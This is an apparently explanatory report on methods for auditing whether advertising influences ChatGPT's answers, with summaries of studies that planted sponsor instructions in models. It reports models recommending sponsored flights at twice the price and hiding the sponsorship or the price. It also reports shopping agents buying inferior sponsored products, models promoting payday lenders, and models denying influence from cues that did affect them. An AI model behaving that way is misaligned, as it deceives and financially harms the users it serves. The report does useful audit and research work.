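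Unequal access for web crawlers, the programs that visit and index pages, can distort the result. OpenAI requires advertisers to allow the crawler that checks their ads, and recommends also allowing its search crawler, which helps a site appear in ChatGPT's search results. If the shop allowed the search crawler only on the pages of advertised products, ChatGPT could mention those products more often because of ordinary search. The shop should give both crawlers the same access to all 12 product pages before the first draw.

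The campaign could also change the answers indirectly, if people see the ad, buy the product and post reviews that ChatGPT then finds. Randomising countries helps to separate this effect from that of the ad system. If a product has a campaign in Canada but not in Australia, new English-language reviews may raise its mentions in both countries, so much of their effect drops out of the comparison. However, any advantage that OpenAI gives the advertiser everywhere also drops out. Randomising products and weeks complements this design because it captures both effects, though it can't separate them.

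A tester can also combine the opt-out with the purchase and ask the shopping questions from accounts with and without ads. This shows whether an advertiser gains mentions even on accounts without ads.

| What the tester randomises | Reading of the claim that it tests | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The ad opt-out | Showing an ad does not change the answer beside it | Favours that sponsors receive on every account; training; choice of model version |
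| Ads for the tester's own products | No advertiser can buy favour | Deals with larger advertisers; training; choice of model version |

Neither experiment tests the broadest reading, that having an ad business changes nothing. The purchase experiment also tests only small advertisers, and a result for a $25-a-day campaign may not apply to large ones, which can negotiate with OpenAI's sales staff. OpenAI also knows who is buying, because its *Ads Manager Beta account setup* requires a registered legal name for business verification.

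### Why the test has to run in the chatbot itself

Because the ads run in ChatGPT, prompts sent through the API, the connection that lets software query a model directly, bypass the system the tester wants to examine. The API would be much easier to use, but it can also be a poor guide to how the chatbot behaves in other respects.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared web interfaces with APIs for seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Between March and May 2026, they took questions from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and submitted each question five times to the web interface and five times to the closest matching API model. Every run started from a clean browser profile and every question from a new chat. They turned off memory and, where possible, web search and other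 tools. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds.

Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat interfaces. The difference was statistically significant in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT-5.4 Thinking answered 94% of the questions correctly through the API and 75% through ChatGPT. The largest gap, 28 points, was on a test of sycophancy, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the person asking much more often in the chat interface. In a few cases, the chat interface scored higher. Repeated runs agreed less often in the chat interfaces (94.8%) than through the API (96.9%).

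Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the interfaces' behaviour through the API. For five systems, they added publicly circulated versions of the hidden system prompts, but the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning did so in only one of eight comparisons.

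Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the interface and the API used exactly the same model, so different versions may explain part of the gap. Either way, the result of an ad test run through the API may not hold in the chatbot. The tester also cannot assume that one subscription represents the others. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which have no ads, so their numbers do not describe the ad-supported tiers.

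Testing through the interface is slow. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions in three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit. They also warn that providers' terms of service may restrict automated browsing, even for research.

### From prompts to scored answers

The tester fixes the wording of every prompt before the experiment and sends each prompt to both arms. Most prompts should be ones advertisers would pay to appear beside, such as a request for beginner's running shoes. Some should be on health or politics, where OpenAI does not place ads. A difference between the arms on those prompts would suggest a fault in the experiment or an effect of the opt-out's other restrictions.

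All accounts should be new and use the same settings and network, with memory turned off. Before tossing the coins, the tester should check that each account is eligible for ads. OpenAI withholds ads from accounts it predicts belong to minors, based on signals such as the account's age and usual hours of use, so it could misclassify an automated account and never show it an ad. The tester also cannot use new accounts without memory to detect a leak that builds up over many conversations. That test requires a separate batch of accounts that keep memory on and accumulate a history.

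Both arms must run at the same time. Halliday (2026), in *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search*, reported that ChatGPT's citations on queries about brands fell by 41% around the launch of ads and recovered by March. A comparison of January with February could not show whether the ads caused the drop, because a model update or a change in what people were searching for could produce the same pattern. If each prompt goes to both arms within seconds, such changes affect both equally. Datta and colleagues could run only ten browsers at once, so they ran them in blocks of ten and compared browsers only within each block.

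Before the real comparison, the tester runs an A/A baseline, in which both arms keep their ads. This measures how much the answers vary by chance and can expose a faulty analysis. When Tschantz and colleagues compared identically treated browsers, a permutation test gave one false positive in 20 comparisons, but a chi-squared test gave 12. The chi-squared test counted every ad as an independent observation, whereas the permutation test treated each browser as one unit. The tester also needs a positive control, a system with a planted leak, to check that the method can detect a leak.

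The outcomes should cover several ways in which a commercial interest could affect an answer.

| Outcome | How to record it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Brand mentioned | Yes or no | Extra recommendations for an advertiser |
| Rank | Position in the list, with last place if absent | Promotion of a brand that the answer would have named anyway |
| Price | Price of the first item recommended | A drift towards expensive products, whatever the brand |
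| Tone | A score for each product, from hostile to enthusiastic | Softer criticism of an advertiser |
| Omitted rivals | How many brands on a fixed list are missing | Removal of the alternatives |

In the opt-out experiment, the tester doesn't know in advance which companies will advertise. The tester can compile a list of brands from a pilot run, then check the answers in both arms against that list without changing it. Checking each answer only for the brand in the ad below it would bring back the problem that the answer helps to choose the ad.

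The tester must hide which arm each answer came from before people or programs score it. To do this, the tester removes the ads and their labels, reduces every answer to plain text and shuffles the order. A language model can do much of the scoring if people check a sample. Wang and colleagues used one to extract and grade answers, and agreed with it on 98.7% of the 1,280 they reviewed by hand.

Finally, the tester registers the plan by depositing a dated public copy before collecting the data. The plan lists the prompts, the main outcome, the number of answers, the statistical test, the rules for discarding failed runs and the day collection ends. Fixing that day in advance matters because a tester who checks the results ten times along the way, and stops at the first check that is significant at the 5% level, will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time.

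### The permutation test, worked through

Suppose a tester randomly assigns four accounts to keep their ads and four to opt out. Each account asks the same 50 questions, and the tester counts how many of the answers it receives name a certain brand.

| Arm | Answers naming the brand, by account | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on | 14, 12, 11, 9 | 46 |
| Ads off | 10, 8, 7, 6 | 31 |

If the ads have no effect, each account would have produced the same count in either arm, and the high counts ended up together only because of the random draw. There are 70 ways to choose four accounts out of eight. Only two give the chosen group a total of 46 or more. One is the actual draw, and the other swaps the 9 for the 10, for a total of 47. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the ads have no effect, is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

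That calculation counts only increases. If the tester is also looking for decreases, four of the 70 groupings have a gap at least as large in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.06. The same data would pass the increases-only test but fail this one, so the registered plan has to state which version applies.

A permutation test of whether there is any effect does not assume that answers follow a particular distribution or that accounts have no effect on one another. Accounts that share advertisers' budgets may well affect each other. In one of Tschantz and colleagues' experiments, browsers that ran alone saw 37 different ads, while those that ran alongside seven others saw 25. The permutation test remains valid under such conditions, although many standard tests would be unreliable.

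A permutation test needs enough units. Tschantz and colleagues used two groups of five, which can be formed in 252 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/252, or about 0.004. When accounts run in pairs at different times, the tester may exchange labels only within a pair. Four pairs allow only 16 arrangements, so even a perfect result gives a p-value of 1/16, which is above 0.05. A large experiment has too many arrangements to list, so a computer draws a random sample of them.

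### How many answers it takes

Suppose a brand appears in 20% of answers without ads, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 22%. Two choices determine the size of the experiment. One is the significance level, usually 5%, which is the accepted rate of false alarms. The other is the power, usually 80%, which is the probability of detecting the rise if it is real. For two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of answers in each arm is approximately

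*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For rates of 20% and 22%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3316 / 0.0004, or about 6,500 answers per arm. Detecting a rise from 20% to only 21% would take about 25,600 per arm, roughly four times as many.

If each Free account sends ten messages a day, collecting the 13,000 answers for both arms takes 1,300 account-days, for example 100 accounts for 13 days. A university group or a newspaper could do this, but an ordinary user with a few screenshots could not.

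Some outcomes, such as an answer that repeats an advertiser's slogan, are so rare that the tester may never see one. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if none of 6,500 answers contains a slogan, the true rate could still be about one in 2,200.

### When there is no significant difference

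A smaller experiment might collect 200 answers per arm and find the brand in 20% of the answers without ads and 26% of those with ads. The difference is not significant, with a p-value of about 0.15, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 14. A headline might still report that ads do not affect ChatGPT. An experiment of this size would miss a real rise from 20% to 22% more than nine times in ten, so a company that wanted a reassuring result could get one by commissioning a small study.

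Datta and colleagues' work on gender shows how a real effect can fail to reappear. They set simulated users' gender to male or female in Google's ad settings and had them visit job sites. In the first run, the male users saw more ads from a coaching agency that promised high salaries. Three later runs showed no significant difference. The researchers recorded these as "inconclusive" rather than as evidence of equal treatment, since the advertisers might have changed or the effect might have been too small to detect.

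An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would call negligible, such as two points in either direction. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large, and declare equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each, one against a rise of two points and one against a fall of two points.

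With 6,850 answers per arm and rates of 20.0% and 20.4%, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to +1.5 points, so the arms are equivalent within two points. In the experiment with 200 answers, the interval extends far beyond that margin, so the experiment was too small to show whether the arms are equivalent.

If both true rates are 20%, showing equivalence within two percentage points with 80% power takes (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.32 / 0.0004, or about 6,850 answers per arm. A small real difference would require far more answers, because the confidence interval must then be narrower to fit inside the margin.

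| Aim, with 80% power | Answers per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 20% to 22% | 6,500 |
| Detect a rise from 20% to 21% | 25,600 |
| Show equivalence within 2 points, if the true difference is zero | 6,850 |
| Show equivalence within 2 points, if the true difference is 1 point | 20,100 |
| Show equivalence within 1 point, if the true difference is zero | 27,400 |

Even a two-percentage-point rise, from 20% to 22%, gives a brand 10% more mentions, and many companies would pay for that. To choose the margin, the tester has to judge how much influence matters and defend that judgement before seeing the results.

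With 100,000 answers per arm, a half-point rise is also statistically significant even though it falls well within a two-point equivalence margin. OpenAI's promise has no margin, so such a result would contradict it, even if the effect on most users were small. An equivalence result supports only the weaker claim that any influence on this outcome, for these prompts, is smaller than the margin. No experiment can establish that there is no influence at all, because nobody can test every input.

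### Many outcomes and related answers

Five outcomes in each of 20 product categories make 100 comparisons. If ads have no effect, about five will be significant at the 5% level anyway. A tester who reports only those five will seem to have found an effect. The simplest remedy is to name one main outcome in advance and treat the rest as leads for a new experiment. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons the threshold falls to 0.0005, and detecting the rise from 20% to 22% takes about 15,500 answers per arm instead of 6,500. Wang and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

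AdFisher can look for unexpected differences without this penalty. It trains a classifier on part of the data to guess a simulated user's group from the ads that user saw, then tests the classifier on data held back from training. There is only one final test, however many patterns the program tries during training. In one experiment, half of the simulated users visited websites about substance abuse, and the classifier picked out ads for a rehabilitation centre, which only those users had received. A tester could train a similar classifier to guess from an answer's text whether the account had ads.

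Equivalence tests, by contrast, don't need a corrected threshold if the tester claims equivalence only when all five outcomes pass, because a single failure blocks the claim. But with five unrelated outcomes and 80% power for each, a system with no leak would pass all of them only about a third of the time.

The sample sizes above assume that every answer is independent, which is rarely true. Fifty answers from one account may resemble each other because the provider has placed that account in an undisclosed trial of a new model. If *m* is the number of answers per account and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the tester has to multiply the required number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 50 answers per account and a correlation of 0.02, this nearly doubles the requirement, from 6,500 to about 12,900. With ten answers per account it rises to about 7,700, so it is better to spread the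 questions over many accounts. Similarly, in tests with bought ads the unit is one product in one week, so asking another thousand questions in the same week cannot replace testing more weeks or products.

Answers to the same prompt also resemble each other, but the tester can use this to get by with fewer answers. Suppose a brand appears in 40% of answers to half of the prompts and never in answers to the rest. If both arms receive the same prompts equally often and the analysis compares them prompt by prompt, differences between prompts no longer add noise, and the tester needs about a quarter fewer answers. The result then applies only to those prompts. To generalise to other questions, the tester needs a large random sample of prompts rather than many repetitions of a few.

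### AI agents as test users

Fixed prompts cannot reproduce a conversation in which the user reacts to each reply. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate users. They tested the social network X, but the design could also work for chatbots.

They wrote 14 personas, each with a demographic background and political views drawn from US survey data, and created 80 accounts for each persona. In the 24 days from the US election of November 2024, the resulting 1,120 agents read posts on X and chose whether to like them, follow their authors, read the replies or move on. Within each persona, the researchers randomly assigned the accounts to four groups. One was a baseline, and each of the others changed the age, gender or location that X could see. The instructions that governed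 the agent's behaviour stayed the same. If *π* stands for those instructions, *s*₀ and *s*₁ for two versions of the visible profile, and *Y* for an outcome such as the share of political posts, the effect is

Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*].

E stands for the average over many accounts. In a study of ads, *s*₀ would be an account without ads, *s*₁ would be an account with ads, and *π* would be the instructions for, say, a student on a tight budget looking for a laptop.

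The agents collected more than 200,000 views of posts. Averaged over all personas, changing the age, gender or location had little effect on most outcomes. Within individual personas, however, about twice as many effects were significant as chance would produce, some upwards and some downwards. An ad system could produce a similar pattern by steering wealthy users towards expensive products and poorer ones towards cheap credit. The average price might not change, so an equivalence test on the average could pass even though the ads changed the advice both groups received. A tester who suspects this should register the subgroups in advance and collect enough answers for each.

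Agents also complicate the comparison, because what an agent asks next depends on the last reply. If one chatbot answer mentions a brand and the other doesn't, later answers may differ partly because the agent went on to ask different questions. The total difference matters to users, but noninterference concerns answers to identical inputs. To test it, the researcher can analyse the first replies separately, or record one agent's messages and replay them word for word in both arms.

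## Experiments that plant a commercial objective in a model

When a tester finds no difference between ChatGPT accounts with and without ads, the ads may not affect the answers, or the test may be too weak to detect the effect. Researchers can remove this doubt by planting a commercial objective in a model. They then know which product the model has been asked to favour and can measure how much its answers change.

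### A sponsored flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as the assistant on a flight-booking site. A customer in New York needed to fly to Mumbai that day, and the model saw two flights with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, on a sponsoring airline, cost $1,200 to $1,500. The system prompt listed three sponsors, with an instruction to "prioritize displaying" their flights, which left the model free to recommend the cheaper one. The researchers drew the sponsors at random for each trial, so an airline that a model already favored was as likely to be the cheap option as the expensive one.

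Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Two other wordings of the instruction gave similar results.

In a second experiment, the customer named the cheaper airline and asked to book with it. Many models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, GPT-5.1 in 88% of its replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, times or stops. But on average, 65% of the replies that raised the sponsored flight did not say that it was sponsored, and 21% concealed its price. The system prompt contained no instruction to hide or disclose either fact.

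| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Raised it without disclosing the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

The second column of figures covers only the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus did best on the first measure and worst on the second, so a model's score on one kind of commercial bias does not reliably predict its score on another.

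Customers with prestigious jobs, such as neurosurgeons, got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, against 49% for customers such as warehouse workers. That may be reasonable, since View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* pointed out that a richer customer might be willing to pay more for a preferred airline. The experiment has no arm without the sponsorship instruction, so it can't show how often a model would have suggested the expensive flight to a neurosurgeon anyway. The effect of the instruction may therefore be smaller than Grok's 83% rate of sponsored recommendations.

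*CAVEAT* (2026) tested AI agents that shop on simulated websites, with and without sponsored placements. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product every time when the site had no sponsored placement, and 63.3% of the time when it did. When the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot, the agent's purchases of it rose from none in 60 trials to 48 in 60. The slots were labelled "sponsored", and the agent had no instructions to favour them.

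### What a second team could reproduce

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the flight experiment on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found the same main result. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. All ten open-weight models again favoured the sponsor more often when the customer had a prestigious job.

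A finding about motives held up too. Wu and colleagues had told the models how much commission the site would earn and how much money the customer had. They then fitted a logistic regression in which the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight are

*α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ.

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the customer's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. *α* is the model's baseline leaning towards the sponsor, and *β* and *γ* measure how much it responds to the customer's costs and the site's income. Most models responded to the customer's costs, but fewer responded to the commission. In the replication, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often GPT-3.5 favoured the sponsored flight by at most seven percentage points, whereas raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.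 GPT-3.5 seems to have followed the request to favour sponsors unless the customer couldn't afford the flight, without trying to maximise the site's revenue.

The GPT-4o result did not reproduce as well. The model chose the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with the 71% that Maier and colleagues calculate from the original regression. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model behind the name. It is doubtful that GPT-3.5's baseline matches the original as closely as they report. They compare their *α* of 0.81 with the original 0.86, but theirs is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The original values of *α* all lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities would, and if they are probabilities, the comparison is between 69% and 86%. The two regressions also treat wealth differently, which alone could shift the baseline.

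The most worrying result concerns payday lenders. Both teams told models to promote two such lenders when the models believed it "necessary for the user's benefit", then had a user describe a money problem, such as being short of rent. Of the ten models Wu and colleagues tested, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, while the other nine did so at least 60% of the time. Maier and colleagues counted a promotion in all 200 replies from the OpenAI models and in 958 of 1,000 from the others. However, their program searched for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also count a warning against such loans. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated this error at below 2%, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 10%.

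A language model judged which flight each reply recommended, and the measured sponsored rate depended on which judge was used, even for a simple choice between two flights. For the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, the rate was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with an open-weight judge and 71% with GPT-4o mini.

Maier and colleagues also tried adding a short request to the customer's message.

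| What the customer added | Sponsored rate, ten open-weight models | Sponsored rate, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

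The last request worked best, but it asks for the cheapest flight as well as a table, so the experiment does not show that a table alone would help. The request to disregard sponsorship is more informative because it almost eliminated the sponsored recommendations without mentioning price. This suggests that the instruction, rather than a tendency to recommend expensive flights, caused most of them, although the request may also have made the models avoid sponsored flights. Someone who tests a chatbot by asking for the cheapest option or a neutral comparison could therefore miss a bias that affects people who simply ask for a recommendation.

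### Measuring influence in money

If two sales messages (cues) each lead a model to favour the sponsor in 100% of its answers, that percentage cannot show which cue is stronger. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this problem by raising the price of the promoted product until the model chooses it only half the time. They call the premium at that point the cue's price-equivalent. Formally, it is the smallest premium *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ 1/2, where *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model picks the promoted product at that premium.

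In one case, GPT-4o chose between two pairs of headphones with the same price, rating and specifications, but one description also had the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." GPT-4o picked that pair in all 144 trials. The researchers then raised its price by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%. To estimate the premium at which GPT-4o would pick it half the time, they drew a straight line between the two neighbouring points on either side of 50%. For illustration, if GPT-4o had picked it in 56% of trials at a 12% premium and 16% at 18%, the line would cross 50% at 12 + 6 × (56 − 50)/(56 − 16) = 12.9%. They report a premium of 12.9% for this sentence (95% confidence interval 10.9% to 17.1%), which is about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones.

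Models often prefer whichever product comes first, so each product appeared first in half the trials and had the added sentence in half. When that sentence was neutral instead of a sales message, its effect was only 2.0%.

A tester who looks only at choice rates can misjudge which message has more influence, because price-equivalents can rank the messages in the opposite order. A product labelled "Only a few left in stock" was chosen 95% of the time at equal prices, but the message's price-equivalent was only 1.6%. A product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" was chosen only 72% of the time over a rival described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", but the difference in wording had a price-equivalent of 22.3%.

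These sentences come from sellers, not the provider, but the method would also work for a planted instruction. In the flight experiment, the sponsored ticket always cost at least 70% more than the alternative. Eighteen models still chose it more than half the time, so for them the price-equivalent of the sponsorship must be above 70%. The comparison with 12.9% is rough because the products and most of the models differ, but a line in the system prompt appears to affect choices far more than a boast in a product description.

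Price-equivalents are harder to compare across models, because a model that ignores prices will appear very easy to influence. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-selling headphones at more than double the price. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10% and neither had a sales message, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Buecheler and colleagues therefore recommend always running the price test without a message as well.

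### Whom the agent works for

A model may also favour sponsors because of its assigned role. Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's interest, only in the booking site's, or equally in both. Most models moved in the expected direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor more often after nearly every version, often in over 90% of trials even when told to serve only the customer. In the replication, the customer-only sentence reduced GPT-4o's bias without removing it, lowering its rate of sponsor recommendations from 45% to 26%.

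Wadi and Ma (2026) examine the same factor in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, whose subtitle calls the effect "role-induced sponsorship bias". According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), they vary the party for whom a shopping agent acts. If the products, prices and sponsored labels stay the same while the agent switches from acting for the shopper to acting for the shop, a change in its choices is an effect of the role. Such an effect would matter for independence claims because a prompt can assign a role without naming any advertiser. A search of the system prompt for brand names would find nothing in "You are the assistant of an online shop", even if those words made the model more likely to recommend sponsored goods.

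Wadi and Ma cover decision models as well as language models. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) explains that decision models choose among fixed options without generating text. They too respond to nudges in a web page's design. Buecheler and colleagues tested one called Jev and found that the best-seller sentence was worth 2.0%, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, while a stronger version ("The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers") was worth 15.4%. Because a decision model produces no text whose tone or explanations could be assessed, the tester has to rely entirely on its choices.

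### What users notice

If users could spot commercial influence, complaints would be a cheap form of monitoring. Two experiments suggest that most cannot.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a ChatGPT-like chatbot that worked ads into its replies. The system inferred the user's interests from the conversation, randomly picked one of ten products related to the current topic and prompted the model to include it. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, with unlabelled ads or with labelled ads. Even with the label, 49% noticed no ads. Participants rated the replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the ad-free ones, but found the practice manipulative once they learned of it. The ads lowered the model's scores on some standard benchmarks by only about 2%, so ordinary quality checks might also have missed them.

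In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored and promoted those books in one of five ways. They then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which products the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the products a participant named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

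| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked higher in a search engine | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

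Because the sponsored books were a random fifth of the catalogue, shoppers with no outside influence would choose one about 20% of the time. This gave the researchers a neutral baseline, which is hard to define for a real chatbot. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker and harder for shoppers to notice. A comparison with the neutral chatbot would still usually detect it with about 180 shoppers in each group, even though hardly any of those shoppers could have identified the sponsored books.

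The persuaded shoppers did not seem dissatisfied either. When offered a dollar in place of the book, they kept the book about as often as the other shoppers did, and learning the truth lowered the share who kept it by only about five percentage points.

### Why the model's own account cannot settle it

A suspicious user might ask the chatbot whether an advertiser influenced its answer. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models a similar question about moral choices rather than purchases. In one task, a model had to choose which of two groups of people to save. It faced each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with a matched cue favouring the other. A typical cue was one sentence, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of one group.

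The cues changed choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average across three sets of tasks, while repeating the same prompts without a cue changed them by only 1 to 2.5 points. In the rescue task, nearly 18% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue. An instruction to favour a sponsor could likewise make a model recommend that sponsor less. This would still be a leak, but a test that looked only for increases in recommendations would miss it.

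Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and, if so, whether it had worked. In 78% of the trials with a significant backfire, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. But DeepSeek, which rarely backfired, admitted the effect in 92% of such trials in the rescue task.

Some of the denials may be correct. Suppose a cue raises the share of answers that name a brand from 40% to 55%. Of every 55 answers that name the brand, perhaps 40 would have done so without the cue. A single conversation doesn't give the model or an outside tester enough information to determine which group an answer belongs to, so an admission is no more reliable than a denial.

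Other problems apply particularly to commercial chatbots. A provider or operator can instruct the model to deny any influence. If the bias came from training, the conversation may contain no cue for the model to identify. If ChatGPT has no access to the ads beside its answers, as OpenAI says, it has no direct information about them to report.

### Planted leaks as positive controls

Planted objectives show whether a test works, so they are useful even to someone who only wants to test a live chatbot. Maier and colleagues' first attempt at the flight experiment found a sponsored rate of just 4.7%. They had limited the judge model to 64 tokens, and it used them all on hidden reasoning before reaching a verdict, so the program recorded every reply as unclear. In another early version, the judge read the tested model's private reasoning as well as its reply, found the word "sponsoring" in the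 reasoning, and concluded that the model had told the customer about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, but the team had expected about 96% based on the published results.

The team found these errors because its results did not match the published ones. Someone testing ChatGPT's ads has no published rate to compare with, so similar errors might have led them to report that advertisers do not influence the chatbot's answers. A positive control guards against this. The tester gives a model an instruction like the one in the flight experiment and mixes its answers with the real ones before scoring. If the analysis does not detect the planted influence, its failure to detect any in the real answers is weak evidence that there is none.

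A leak of 40 points or more is too easy to detect to be a good test, but the tester can shrink it by using the planted instruction in only some conversations. For example, if the instruction raises mentions of a brand from 20% to 70% and the tester uses it in one of every 25 conversations, chosen at random, the average rises by 50/25, or two percentage points, to 22%. By repeating this, the tester can measure how often the whole procedure detects a two-point leak.

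A control shows only that the test can find leaks of the same kind, so to imitate biased retrieval, the tester has to plant the bias in the pages the model reads. *The Illusion of Choice* reports an experiment that combined poisoned sources with a system prompt telling the model to reframe the evidence. In tasks with known right answers, this lowered the accuracy of human participants by up to 50 percentage points and that of AI agents by up to 28. Because the experiment changed both the sources and the prompt, the result does not show how much the sources alone lowered accuracy. A control for retrieval should change only the sources, as *CAVEAT* did with its sponsored slots.

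The tester should also plant the leak in the model version under test, since GPT-4o's response to the same instruction seems to have changed within months. Even then, the tester has to use the API, where a model can behave differently than in the chat interface.

### If sponsors never enter the prompt

Planting an instruction shows how a model would respond to it, but not whether any company has given a model such an instruction. View from the Wing made this objection to the flight experiment, arguing that it showed only that language models follow instructions, which is desirable for safety. The objection is right about the evidence, since the researchers wrote the system prompts themselves. But the models did not always obey. Claude 4.5 Opus ignored the request to promote payday lenders, and GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsor even when instructed to serve only the customer. Each model's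 response to commercial instructions therefore has to be measured separately.

Providers can also reply that real ad systems keep sponsors out of the prompt, as OpenAI says of ChatGPT. If that is true, OpenAI's own ads cannot affect answers the way the planted instructions did. But this reply does not cover every product. A booking site that builds its assistant on a provider's model can use the same system prompt as Wu and colleagues, regardless of how the provider handles its own ads. In Google's test of sponsored entries in AI Mode, Gemini writes the accompanying text.

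Even in ChatGPT, sponsors kept out of the prompt could still influence answers through retrieval, memory, training or the choice of model version. Retrieval can bring in sponsored content even if the provider favours no one, because an online shop's page may contain the shop's own sponsored listings, like those that misled the agent in *CAVEAT*.

Wu and colleagues left commercial objectives introduced through training for others to study. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* shows what such a bias in the weights might look like. When coding agents could choose which company's AI tools to build into a program, Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. Codex mostly switched when told that the other company's product was better, but Claude did not. The preference benefits the maker even if the company did not intend it,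 and it may have arisen simply because the model saw more examples of its maker's tools in training.

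## Studies of deployed chatbots that carry ads

Experiments with planted instructions show how strongly a sponsor can sway a model when the prompt favours that sponsor. Studies of live products examine ads that companies have actually bought and answers that researchers don't control. The first of these studies appeared in the summer of 2026. Most were designed to describe the ads, not to test whether they change the answers, but marketers and journalists have used them to draw conclusions about the answers.

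### Who sees the ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* on 5 August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they ran a "sock puppet" audit, in which researchers create accounts for invented users and record what a platform shows them. Their 91 accounts represented people of different incomes and racial groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. The accounts collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations, using 335 prompts.

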